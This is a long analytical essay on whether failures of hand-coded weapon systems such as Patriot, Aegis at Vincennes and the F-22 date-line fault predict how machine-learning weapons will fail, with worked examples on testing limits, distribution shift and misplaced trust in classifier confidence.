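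With a learned system, investigators lose only part of what they had before. If they have the sensor data and a saved copy of the model, they can rerun the model on that data and should get the same label. An ordinary classifier with fixed weights repeats the same calculation, so Cummings's claim that neural networks give a different output every time, even for the same input, is wrong for such models. Outputs vary when developers build in random choices, as they do in many chatbots, or when the model keeps learning in the field. The warning from Americans for Responsible Innovation about enemy deception depends on repeatability, because an opponent can engineer a misleading input only if the model responds to it consistently.

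Investigators can also alter the recording a little at a time, for example by hiding an aircraft's wings, and see when the label changes. They would learn what mattered in that case, but not a general rule they could check against the next one.

The military ethicist Joseph Chapa raised a related problem at a congressional hearing in September 2026, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Statistical systems can give a very different output after a small change in the input. Written rules can too, since a rule that labels anything faster than 1,000 metres a second a missile gives different labels at 999 and 1,001. But engineers know where that threshold is and can test on both sides of it, while an image classifier has many thresholds that nobody has mapped. Knowing where to test seems to be the real advantage of readable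 rules before an accident, and it shrinks as a rule-based program grows too long for anyone to search.

Better records would help with both kinds of software. A US Senate committee has approved text that would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The same text would assign realistic testing of these systems to a Pentagon office that faces a two-thirds budget cut.

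### Accuracy without explanation

Some proponents of the argument acknowledge that a system can be harder to explain and still make fewer mistakes, so opacity alone is not evidence of a high error rate. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want testing standards to put real-world performance ahead of interpretability, which has no standard measure yet. Americans for Responsible Innovation credits Maven with improving accuracy and reducing analysts' errors when people decide what to do with its results.

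The best answer is that opacity makes a low error rate harder to believe. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes in 10,000 independent trials. Testers can find the highest error rate p that would still produce such a clean result one time in 20:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0003

Testers can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about three in 10,000, but only for cases like the ones in the trials, and war will produce other cases. An engineer can work out what a short written rule will do in a case nobody has tried, but with a large learned model she has little evidence besides the trials. That is a strong argument for broader testing, though it doesn't show that the model will do worse than the rule it replaces.

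Cummings draws roughly this conclusion. She opposes a general ban on AI in weapons, partly because the same techniques run household devices. She asks instead for certification and physical test ranges, since simulation alone may never expose hidden faults. But she wants generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, kept out of weapon control until researchers can predict its fabrications. Much of her evidence on how generative AI reasons comes from tests of GPT-4, released in 2023, and is a poor guide to current models.

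The ICRC would not accept good average performance as sufficient. It holds that commanders must judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, which they cannot do if they don't know how the weapon will respond. But a weapon's errors can be predictable overall even when nobody can predict or explain each one. A gunner cannot say where each shell will land, yet knows the spread well enough to decide whether to fire near a village. A machine-learning weapon with a well-measured spread of errors might meet the same standard in a tightly limited setting, though in an unfamiliar city nobody would have measured that spread.

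### A rule that might exempt Patriot

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. It cites research, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, to argue that people understand very little of a situation in under three seconds and little more after about seven.

Much of the group's case that human supervisors fail comes from Patriot. It describes the order to ready the launchers, which led to White's death, and says the crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds to act. If the British inquiry's figure of about a minute is right, that crew had far longer than the proposed minimum and still fired. The group does say that more time is not enough without training and better displays.

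The proposal also exempts defensive systems that must respond without delay, which would presumably include a Patriot battery facing ballistic missiles. The exemption makes sense if the main worry is attack weapons in cities, where a five-second pause will often do little harm. But it would leave crews like those in 2003 without the guarantee, even if a learned classifier replaced Patriot's written rules.

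## The view that the old failures overstate the danger or say little about it

Some writers who worry less about learned weapons think better software would have prevented many of the old accidents. Others point out that armed forces have used automated weapons for decades, so a few disasters give a false impression. One could also argue that the new systems are too different for the old accidents to be evidence of anything, but this conflicts with the other two claims. Anyone who says that learned software would have recognised the Tornado in 2003 is treating that accident as relevant, and anyone who offers decades of safe use as a guide to the future is treating the older systems' record as relevant.

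### Software that makes fewer mistakes

Larry Lewis, who analysed mistaken attacks by American forces for CNA, a research organisation that advises the US Navy, has made the most detailed case for improvement. He starts from how often people make mistakes. CNA (2018) reports that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and that friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 American casualties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 2011, soldiers in Afghanistan's Kunar province who saw what looked like a weapon on somebody's back fired on girls cutting grass with sickles, killing one and wounding four.

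Software that could tell a sickle from a rifle might have prevented that attack. Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, thinks AI could reduce such misidentifications. He judges the real risk from the most common worries about military AI to be "low", partly because he believed that AI with abilities as broad as a person's was many decades away, which looks much less certain now. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* later identified 12 ways civilians came to harm in more than 2,000 incidents, and concluded that AI could at least partly reduce all of them.

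American officials have made a similar argument at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, a 2018 US paper, suggests that AI could search hours of drone video for civilians whom commanders would otherwise overlook. It also offers guided weapons as a precedent. American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties over seven years against the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations treats doubts about whether machines can tell soldiers from civilians as a technical problem that needs a technical solution.

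The bridge is a poor precedent for this purpose because its identity was never in doubt. Guidance helps a weapon hit the chosen target, and in 2003 the Patriot crew chose the wrong one. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) make the same point in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, where they write that guided munitions do not protect civilians whom an attacker has mistaken for a target. The tools they propose are more relevant. One would warn operators that the vehicle on their screen is no longer the one they started following, a mix-up similar to the one the reused track number may have caused on Vincennes. But they also write that they do not see armed forces seeking equipment for its value in protecting civilians, so their work is evidence of what AI could do if armed forces bought it for that purpose.

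Lewis considers air defence one of the easier settings because software can already separate some targets by how they move. His example, a hypersonic missile and an airliner, is a very easy pair to tell apart. Patriot also relied partly on movement, and it mistook a descending Tornado for an anti-radiation missile. CNA's report is more careful on this point and adds that the risk of fratricide remains even where civilians are rare.

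### What a better classifier would leave in place

Suppose engineers replaced the old recognition software with a classifier that labelled objects more accurately from the same sensor data. It would address some of the recorded causes and leave others untouched:

| Recorded cause | Where it occurred | Would a better classifier help? |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria too broad | Patriot, 2003 | Probably, if its training data included friendly aircraft on similar paths |
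| Sunlight or radar interference that resembled a missile | Oko; probably Patriot, 2003 | Possibly, if the sensor recorded some difference |
| No friendly IFF reply | Patriot, 2003; Gettysburg | Partly, by giving more weight to other evidence |
| Altitude hard to read or easy to misreport | Vincennes | Hardly; the ship needed a clearer display |
| Faulty data link | Gettysburg | No |
| An order to ready launchers that caused one to fire | Patriot, 2003 | Only by preventing the false label in the first place |
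| Clock arithmetic | Patriot, 1991 | No; the fault was in tracking |

The improvement argument is therefore strongest for the Tornado, and perhaps for Oko. It is weak where the necessary information existed but did not reach the person who needed it, and Lewis's own research suggests that this is common. Lewis reports in *AI Safety* (2019) that in friendly-fire incidents, somebody in the force usually knew the target was friendly but nobody told the person who fired.

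White's death fits this pattern. According to CNA, an American E-3 radar aircraft had tracked the two F/A-18s and reported them as friendly. Patriot tracked them as unknown and did not match its tracks to the E-3's. Planners had also placed Patriots near Karbala without setting up corridors for aircraft returning to base. A better classifier might have avoided labeling White's aircraft a missile, but it would not have set up the corridors or matched the tracks.

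A 2010 attack in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, shows that correct recognition alone may not prevent civilian casualties. Analysts watching drone video noticed children with a group of vehicles and told the drone's crew. The ground troops responsible for deciding whether to attack never learned of the warning. Helicopters fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties.

AI may also help with this problem by moving information instead of classifying objects. In May 2026, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" during the campaign against Iran. According to *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026), the tool converts top-secret intelligence about threats to a lower classification and makes it available in cockpits within two or three seconds. People would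 have needed 20 to 30 minutes to do the same work.

Conley said that data supported his claim, but Seck's report gives no figure for the aircraft saved. The time saving is easier to believe, and it matters for any accident in which a warning arrives late. The time saving is only indirect evidence about fratricide, because the tool warned crews about Iranian threats. Telling an air-defence battery which aircraft are friendly would be a similar task, but somebody would have to build the connection to the battery.

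Better software can also make people less careful. CNA describes a study of Afghanistan in which drone strikes caused civilian-casualty incidents at ten times the rate of strikes by crewed aircraft, even though the drones had excellent cameras and precise weapons. CNA blames a complicated chain of command, poor sharing of information and a belief that good equipment made careful procedures less necessary. People flew these drones remotely, and the finding applies only to that place and period, but it is a clear reason not to judge a weapon's safety by the quality of its sensors.

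A simple calculation shows how misplaced trust could cancel an improvement (all the figures are invented). Suppose software mislabels one friendly aircraft in 10,000, and the crew fails to catch one wrong label in ten. Over 40,000 flights:

4 wrong labels × 0.1 = 0.4 mistaken shots on average

A new classifier mislabels only one aircraft in 50,000, but the crew is so impressed that it now misses half of the wrong labels:

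0.8 wrong labels × 0.5 = 0.4 mistaken shots on average

The classifier is five times as accurate, but the number of mistaken shots is the same. Lewis would counter overconfidence by letting crews practise with the real system and showing them how well it performed. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons, has a similar worry about higher levels of command. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Schneider introduces an interview with Horowitz by saying that the real risks lie less in killer drones than in generals who trust their dashboards too much.

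### Whether the old accidents are evidence at all

Few writers say outright that accidents with rule-based weapons reveal nothing about learned ones, but many accept the premise that claim would need. Horowitz (2016) wrote that nearly all sides in the debate agree that lethal autonomous weapons would differ fundamentally from the weapons of the day. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* distinguishes automated systems, which apply clear, repeatable rules to unambiguous sensor data, from autonomous ones, which make decisions under uncertainty. Lewis adds that standard military testing suits systems that follow fixed rules but may not suit ones that change as they learn.

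Probability theory gives the claim a precise form. Let H be the prediction that learned weapons will often misidentify aircraft, and let F be the fact that Patriot misidentified one. F is evidence for or against H only if it was more likely under one than the other. The old accident therefore counts for nothing if:

P(F | H) = P(F | not H)

This view is plausible when the cause was peculiar to the old software. For example, Patriot's two ways of converting clock time have no bearing on whether an image classifier can recognise an aircraft. The view is much less plausible for the causes in the common-cause argument, such as a crew that trusts what its screen shows, because rule-based and machine-learning weapons share them.

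The distinction between unambiguous data and uncertainty also doesn't fit the accidents very well. Oko and Patriot applied fixed rules to uncertain data, and that was a large part of the trouble.

The claim that the old failures are no evidence about learned systems is much stronger when it concerns how often a new weapon will fail. It would be absurd to predict that a learned system will match the 18 percent fratricide rate that Hawley calculated for Patriot.

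### Decades of routine use

The track-record argument starts from the long history of automated weapons. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traces American weapons with autonomous functions back eight decades, to the homing torpedoes and bombs of the Second World War. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, calls autonomous weapons "a mainstay of modern militaries". His examples include Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that many navies use to shoot down incoming missiles. According to Horowitz, more than two dozen armed forces had guns of this type that could fire automatically.

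Ford (2020), then a US assistant secretary of state, argued in *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* that sea mines, homing munitions and Phalanx have all picked out targets by following rules that people wrote, and that "the sky hardly fell upon their adoption". The United States told the UN talks in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) that autonomy has "already been used sensibly" to select targets and decide when to engage them.

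These writers are right that nobody can judge a weapon from its disasters alone. But years in service are a poor measure of safety, because a gun can guard a ship for 20 years without ever encountering a doubtful target. The relevant figure is the number of times the weapon had to tell friend from enemy, which may be small. Thirty engagements without a mistake would be consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with an error rate of more than 9 percent.

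The setting also seems to explain much of the good record. Ford writes that crews switch Phalanx to automatic only under intense threat at sea, presumably when the only aircraft nearby are hostile. He suggests that more autonomy might be acceptable in other places with few civilians, including air battles over a front line and defence against ballistic missiles. Missile defence is a poor example, because friendly forces can be shot by mistake even where there are no civilians. The Patriot crews thought they were defending against ballistic missiles when they killed White, and the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

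Wood's better argument is that engineers learn from failures if the public lets them admit their mistakes. He uses Scharre's example of the F-22s at the International Date Line but treats it as a partial success, because the aircraft got home and engineers soon fixed the fault. He argues that if every error brought calls to cancel the project, a manufacturer might keep its aircraft away from the line and say nothing. The United States (2019) has added that new technology could make incidents easier to investigate. Both arguments depend on someone acting on the lessons, but the Army had seen Patriot misclassify tracks in tests before the war and did not fully correct the problem.

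### The symmetry problem

Governments want the old systems to count as precedents. Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) points out that Aegis and Patriot meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon when set to fire automatically, and that states that field them have called a ban premature. The American paper on humanitarian benefits cites a more favorable example, a land-based version of Phalanx that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, and mentions neither the Patriot shootdowns nor Vincennes.

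If the new weapons are too different for the old failures to count, however, the old successes do not count either. This follows from the condition above. Let S be the event that Patriot identified an aircraft correctly, so that S happens whenever F does not. If F is equally likely whether or not H is true, then so is S:

P(S | H) = 1 − P(F | H) = 1 − P(F | not H) = P(S | not H)

A government can avoid this problem by specifying which lessons carry over. It might say that Patriot's recognition rules are obsolete, but that the old systems show how commanders can keep a weapon safe by limiting where and when it fires automatically. This is reasonable because those limits do not depend on how the software recognises a target. But the government must then also count the cases where the limits failed. In 2003 the Army used automatic mode in crowded skies, and the order to keep launchers on standby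 did not prevent White's death.

Britain has avoided the problem in a different way. Lawfare contrasts the American case, which relies on concrete examples of older technology that protected civilians, with British scepticism that lethal autonomous weapons will ever exist. On the British view, there is no record to argue about, good or bad, so Britain also cannot cite Phalanx to reassure anyone.

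Critics of autonomous weapons face the same difficulty in reverse. Wood observes that they do not usually object to tested systems such as Phalanx, only to weapons that might act unpredictably or fail to tell soldiers from civilians. A critic who thinks machine learning makes Phalanx's good record irrelevant must explain why Patriot's bad record still matters. Americans for Responsible Innovation has a partial answer, because many of the lessons it draws from Patriot concern the operators, who had too little time and training. Those lessons can still apply when the software changes, but so can lessons from whatever Phalanx crews have done well.

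## Whether hand-coded weapon logic was predictable in practice

Hand-written weapon software is usually predictable in the sense that the same input always produces the same output. It was much less predictable to the engineers who needed to know how a weapon would behave before it entered service, and to the crews who needed to tell in combat what it was about to do. This matters because people who warn that machine learning will make weapons unpredictable usually assume that the older ones were predictable.

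### Repeatable outputs

Software is deterministic if the same input, in the same internal state, always produces the same output. Hand-written rules are normally deterministic, as is a trained network whose weights no longer change. Determinism therefore doesn't distinguish rule-based weapons from those that use machine learning.

Being able to read a rule doesn't guarantee that you can predict its results. Consider a rule that fits on one line: halve a number if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until you reach 1. Starting from 26 takes ten steps. Starting from 27 takes 111 steps, and the number climbs as high as 9,232 before falling to 1. Anyone can follow the rule and check every step, but hardly anyone would guess from reading it that 26 and 27 behave so differently.

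A weapon's internal state can also include things its crew never thinks about. At Dhahran, it included how long the computer had been switched on.

Even repeatability is hard to achieve in large systems. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), which draws on more than eight years of work on software for military aircraft, points out that a computer that receives signals in an unpredictable order also acts in an unpredictable order. When several computers run at once, an engineer has no single sequence to study. An unlucky combination of sequences once stopped a space shuttle flight from starting, despite extensive testing.

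### The F-22s at the date line

Identical copies of a deterministic program can also fail together. In February 2007, F-22s flying from Hawaii to Japan had computer failures at the International Date Line and had to turn back. Scharre's account of a total shutdown on eight aircraft relies on a retired Air Force general, who told CNN that "all systems dumped", according to a transcript reprinted in Defense Industry Daily.

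Other accounts are milder. The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007) cites an Air Force colonel who said that a "navigation anomaly" had disabled several computer systems on a flight of six aircraft. *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007), the Air Force's own announcement, mentions only a software issue affecting navigation. The Air Force had an obvious reason to downplay the problem, but one remark on television is weak evidence that the systems failed completely, so the colonel's version seems the safest.

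In any of these versions, engineers missed a completely ordinary input. Time reported that the manufacturer had a software patch ready within 48 hours.

### How much testing can establish

Engineers would not need foresight if they could test everything in advance. Suppose a program's behaviour depends only on a set of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether an IFF reply has arrived or whether a launcher is ready. Each added condition doubles the number of combinations:

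| Conditions | Combinations | Time needed at 1,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 12 days |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 35 years |
| 50 | about 1.1 quadrillion | 36,000 years |

Real weapons also respond to speeds, altitudes and the timing of events, which have far more than two possible values. In a 2015 report that Scharre quotes, the US Air Force's chief scientist concluded that autonomous software has "simply too many possible states" for anyone to test them all. Parnas recommended dividing a program into small modules and analysing each one completely, but he warned that surprises still arise from how the modules interact.

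The alternative is to test a sample. After n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Very high reliability is hard to demonstrate by testing alone. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) gives the approximate failure rates behind several safety standards. The strictest level for aircraft software allows one failure in a billion hours, and the next allows one in ten million. Lohn places identification friend or foe (IFF) and missile launch within these two levels. Demonstrating even the less strict rate by testing alone would take 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years on one machine, and the result would hold only for conditions like those in the tests.

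Because of such difficulties, safety standards treat numerical estimates of software reliability with caution. Lohn quotes the US military's system safety standard, which describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine. The arithmetic is the same whether people wrote the software or trained it.

Counting mistakes in the code gives another rough measure. Scharre reports an industry average of 15 to 50 errors in every 1,000 lines, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines. At the lower rates, that would mean:

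20,000 thousand lines × 0.1 to 0.5 errors = 2,000 to 10,000 errors

NASA reduced the number of known errors in the space shuttle's software to about zero, but that program had only around 500,000 lines and took teams of engineers an enormous amount of work. Error counts are also a poor guide to how often a weapon will fail, since many errors never matter in use, and the counts exclude mistakes in the requirements, such as Patriot's overly broad missile criteria.

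### The Aegis tests

GAO's audit *Weapons Testing* (1988), published three weeks after the Vincennes disaster, describes how crews in the Navy's Aegis tests could work out what was coming. Before some tests, aircraft dropped chaff, material that confuses radar, and then left the area. Crews received intelligence notices in advance, and other notices gave the time of a test to within six to eight hours. Because of safety rules and the shape of the range, target drones could approach only from a predictable direction, and the Navy's own testers said it took no "mental magician" to know which one.

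The sea trials covered many situations but included too few attempts at any one of them to be statistically valid. The testers said they did not have enough missiles and targets to do more. Even ten successes in ten attempts would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate was no higher than about 26 percent.

The testers also argued that advance warning didn't matter because Aegis could run fully automatically. That argument is reasonable if the software handles the whole engagement, but it doesn't apply to a case like Vincennes, where people read the displays, reported what they thought they saw and decided to fire.

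In 1986, the Navy tested a newer version of Aegis, designed for destroyers, on land in Moorestown, New Jersey. The test setup had one radar array instead of four, pre-production computers and programs, and no missiles to fire. The Navy justified this partly by pointing to an earlier version that it had tested both at Moorestown and at sea. But GAO found that simulated engagements on land had not been a reliable guide to results at sea.

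The public version omits much of the performance data because it is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how well Aegis did. GAO concluded that the lack of stress in the tests favoured the system and left its performance in more realistic conditions unknown. GAO had warned in an earlier report that both the Aegis cruiser and Patriot would enter service without fully demonstrating their abilities in representative combat conditions. In another review, GAO counted 32 past cases in which weapons tests had not adequately reproduced the conditions of use.

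### Parnas and missile defence

In June 1985 Parnas resigned from a panel that advised the Pentagon on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to defend against nuclear missiles. He believed nobody could ever trust the system's software, whatever the budget.

He first argued that programmers cannot write software to recognise and intercept targets without assuming something about them, and that an opponent might change those targets on the day of battle. Nobody could realistically rehearse a nuclear attack beforehand, and a real one would be over too quickly for anyone to correct the program.

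Parnas described programming as "a trial and error craft". In his experience, military software became reliable only after people had used it and repaired it in the field. For example, programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes covered the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam.

He distrusted artificial intelligence even more, but he meant programs built from hand-written rules. Developers asked experts for their rules of thumb, turned these into a program, and added another rule whenever they found a case it could not handle. He wrote that this usually produced a program "whose behavior is poorly understood and hard to predict". Critics now make much the same complaint about neural networks.

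Other computer scientists disagreed about how much was possible. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft reply by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objected that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. This is correct, but Parnas's claim was about what engineers could do in practice. Scientific American's *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* also judged that reliable software for the project might be impossible.

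His case is weaker for Aegis and Patriot. Both were far smaller than the system Reagan wanted, and engineers had years of use between crises to find faults. But his point about assumptions fits Patriot well, because its designers had prepared for Soviet aircraft and it was used against Iraqi ballistic missiles.

### Hazards that people already knew about

Other people may foresee a failure that surprises the crew. On August 21, 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly to port near Singapore and collided with an oil tanker, killing ten sailors. Its steering and engine controls were on touch screens. According to GlobalSpec's account of the investigation, a sailor transferring control of the engines between stations accidentally transferred the steering as well. The crew believed they had lost steering, and the ships collided about three minutes later.

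The steering system was in a backup mode that let one station take control without the other's agreement. So the software probably worked as intended, even though the bridge crew did not understand what was happening. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* lists the Navy's poor oversight as the main cause and the backup mode as a contributing cause.

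*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on the design. Operators told Navy investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. The people modernising the system had not consulted the Navy's specialists in how crews use equipment. McCain's captain had become used to the backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards, partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions during sea trials. Although this was navigation software rather than a weapon, the people who used it already knew about the hazard.

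Ding finds the same pattern in the weapons cases. Patriot's trouble with IFF had appeared in training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had put a robust fix in place. Pilots disliked flying near Patriot batteries because the radars often locked on to them. John Hawley, the Army psychologist, told Ding that an early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Another researcher told Ding that the danger of automatically reassigning track numbers, as happened on the Vincennes, was well established.

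This record points to neglect more than to unpredictability. However, investigators who know the outcome can pick out the one warning that mattered, while officials at the time may have had a long list of complaints and no way to tell which described a fatal flaw. Some refusals also had technical reasons. When Matt Jaffe asked for an altitude trend on the Aegis display, his managers replied that screen space was short, that operators already had too much to read, and that the radar's beam might be too tall to measure a climb accurately.

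People discovered these hazards mostly by using the equipment, not by reading its rules, and this matters more for the comparison with machine learning. Patriot's IFF problems came to light in exercises, its misclassifications in operational tests, and its clock error in Israeli recordings. Testers and crews can find faults in a learned classifier in all these ways. Jaffe foresaw a problem from the design alone, but it concerned the display, which a weapon with a learned classifier would also need.

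### Reading, bounding and proving rules

Hand-written rules still have an advantage over neural networks, because reviewers can compare the code with explicit design decisions. In Lohn's example of automatic braking, the designers of conventional software decide in advance how the car should respond to its radar and speed. Nobody makes such explicit decisions for a learned model, so reviewers have nothing to compare the code with.

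People can also read a hand-written rule to learn what it will never do. Anyone who read Aegis's rule for automatically labelling aircraft as assumed enemies could be sure that it would not apply to anything as slow as an airliner, and in 1988 it did not.

A hand-written rule can guarantee how a weapon responds to what its sensors report, but the reports may not match what is in the sky. A rule that treats only fast, steeply descending objects as missiles gives no protection when radar interference produces a false track with the right speed and descent. A hybrid weapon could keep some of the predictability of hand-written rules, because engineers can put the same limits around a learned classifier. For example, a rule could block automatic fire at anything below a set speed, whatever the classifier's score.

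Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, gives stronger assurance than reading the code, but the proofs Parnas had seen by 1985 covered only programs of well under 500 lines that performed neatly defined mathematical tasks. He knew of only one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it relied on very unrealistic assumptions.

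In 1977 two Navy research centres asked Parnas to rebuild an existing real-time program using the best academic methods, so that they could compare the two versions. His team wrote complete requirements and a precise mathematical specification for each module, which showed that both were possible for military software. The project was planned for two to four years but was still unfinished after eight, and the team had not yet shown that the methods produced reliable code that was fast and small enough.

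Proof tools have become far more powerful since then, but they still need a correct specification to prove a program against, and the Tornado case lacked one. Even if engineers had proved that Patriot applied its criteria for an anti-radiation missile without error, the battery would still have fired. A proof would have been much more useful against the clock error, because everyone agreed on the right answer.

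### Predictable and understandable

The distinction between predictability and understandability fits these cases best. It comes from *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Arthur Holland Michel's study of both properties in military AI, which UNIDIR announced in *Mystery Machines* (2020). UNIDIR noted "significant ambiguity" about what either word meant. Roughly, software is predictable if people can anticipate what it will do, and understandable if they can work out why it did it.

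Engineers did not foresee the F-22's software fault at the International Date Line, although they understood the software well enough to explain and correct the fault within two days. A learned classifier that has been tested thoroughly in a narrow setting could be predictable there even if engineers cannot explain how it reaches its outputs.

Hand-written rules are therefore clearly easier to understand than machine-learned systems, but their advantage in predictability is smaller than their reputation suggests, especially in large programs. Scharre thinks it is a mistake to call complex systems simply unpredictable, since they may behave as expected in most conditions. But it is hard to know the limits of those conditions.

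Learned systems do have a source of uncertainty that hand-coded ones lacked. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) warns that poor, scarce or biased data can lead to unpredictable results. An engineer who reads a hand-coded rule can at least see the number somebody chose, but can't see a gap in the training data by inspecting the finished model.

Kroll (2018) argues that governments should not accept that some systems are bound to be inscrutable. He wants developers to record their assumptions, choices and reasons for thinking a system adequate, instead of trying to explain each thing it does. For Patriot in 1991, one assumption was that a battery would run for only a few hours at a time. A crew told of this assumption could have acted on it without understanding the code.

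## How much unfamiliar conditions and deliberate deception add

A gap in a model's training data does no harm until the model encounters what the data left out. Distribution shift can expose the gap by accident, as when a war starts in a new place or season, and an enemy can search for one deliberately. Rule-based weapons also had trouble with unfamiliar conditions and deception, though critics of learned weapons present both as new dangers. The important question is how much worse machine learning makes these problems.

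### Why a good test score may not carry over

Developers usually test a model on examples they kept back from training. Lohn points out that they almost always draw these at random from the same collection as the training data, so the test measures how well the model performs on data like its training data.

Suppose a vehicle classifier is right 98 percent of the time in clear weather and 60 percent of the time in snow. (These figures are invented.) Its developers test it on 1,000 scenes, of which 5 percent are snowy, and an army then sends it somewhere 80 percent of scenes are snowy:

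| | Test set | Snowy theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Clear scenes | 950, with 19 errors | 200, with 4 errors |
| Snowy scenes | 50, with 20 errors | 800, with 320 errors |
| Overall accuracy | 96.1% | 67.6% |

The model is the same in both columns. Snow scenes made up a twentieth of the test set but caused more than half of the errors. Sorting the errors by weather would have shown this, but a single overall figure does not. If the test set had contained no snow, the model would have scored 98 percent, and its accuracy in snow could still have been anything from zero to 100 percent.

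Mathematics does offer a guarantee, but a weak one. Let d be the largest difference between the two settings in how common any kind of scene is. If the correct label for each scene stays the same, then:

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + d

Here d is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. A test error of 3.9 percent therefore guarantees only that the error in the snowy theatre will be at most 78.9 percent, and the actual error is 32.4 percent. The guarantee is useful only when the two settings are nearly identical, and no one can promise that wartime conditions will be that close to test conditions.

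Snow changes how objects look. The mix of objects can also change while each one looks the same. Patriot had this problem in 2003, when friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles. A change in the mix affects written rules and learned models in the same way.

Finally, the correct answer itself can change. A building that was a barracks when somebody labelled it may have become something else since.

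### High scores for wrong answers

A classifier's score does not necessarily fall when the input is unfamiliar. For example, the scoring formula from the start of this reference, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), could use only speed, with z = 0.01 × speed − 10. An object moving at 1,000 metres a second would then get a missile score of 0.5, and one at 1,400 would get 0.98. If the training data contained nothing faster than 1,500 and a radar glitch produced a reading of 3,000, the score would be 0.999999998. That is higher than the score of anything in the training data, because the formula depends only on how far an input lies from the dividing line between the two labels.

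Large neural networks are more complicated but can go wrong in a similar way. Many also have to divide their scores among a fixed list of labels. If the list is "tank", "truck" and "car", the network has to label a combine harvester as one of those.

Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Robustness*, call such models "confidently wrong" and describe performance "cliffs", where a seemingly incidental change makes accuracy collapse with little warning. They add that traditional software can be brittle too.

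Lohn's own experiment found a less dramatic effect. He altered 1,000 photographs in ten ways, such as blurring, darkening or partly hiding them, at ten strengths each, and tested five standard networks from the mid-2010s on the results. Accuracy often fell gradually, though some kinds of damage caused a sharper drop. Many small, scattered patches did more harm than one large patch of the same total area. The networks also had different weak points. Two coped fairly well with changes in brightness, and two others with visual noise.

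These results are out of date as a measure of what networks can do, but they are still a useful check on claims that performance falls off a cliff. They don't refute those claims. Lohn damaged the pictures but didn't change the objects or viewpoints, and a new viewpoint may be a much harder test. An average over 1,000 pictures can also decline smoothly even if the network's answer for each picture flips abruptly from right to wrong, and the person deciding whether to fire has only one picture.

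Lohn also cites speech-recognition results showing that a system can outperform people in one set of conditions and do worse than them in another. On clear recordings of newspaper text, the system got 3.1 percent of words wrong, compared with 5.0 percent for people. On real recordings with background noise, it got 21.6 percent wrong, compared with 11.8 percent for people.

Separate software can watch for unfamiliar inputs and pass them to a person. This helps if there is a safe alternative to acting, and many weapons have one because they can hold their fire. It helps much less when an air-defense battery has seconds to stop a real missile, or when jamming has cut a drone off from its operator.

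### The Air Force's missile test

The best-known military example of false confidence is a US Air Force test that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer, described in 2021. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental target-recognition program performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its accuracy at 90 percent, and he blamed the training data.

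Simpson gave no number of trials and did not name the program, so the figures are only rough. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed at the same time, and the account does not show which of these changes hurt performance. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25 percent "in real conditions", which suggests a failure in the field, but the score came from a test.

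Even so, the gap between 25 and 90 matters a great deal for how armed forces might use such software. An obvious safeguard is to have a person check any label that scores below a threshold such as 0.8. If the program's scores really were around 0.9, that safeguard would have missed most of the mistakes.

Patriot's software also mislabeled its target as an anti-radiation missile and showed the crew no sign that the label was uncertain. Their training had taught them to trust it. A learned system can attach a confidence score to the same kind of mistake, and a false "90 percent" may be more persuasive than a bare label because it looks measured.

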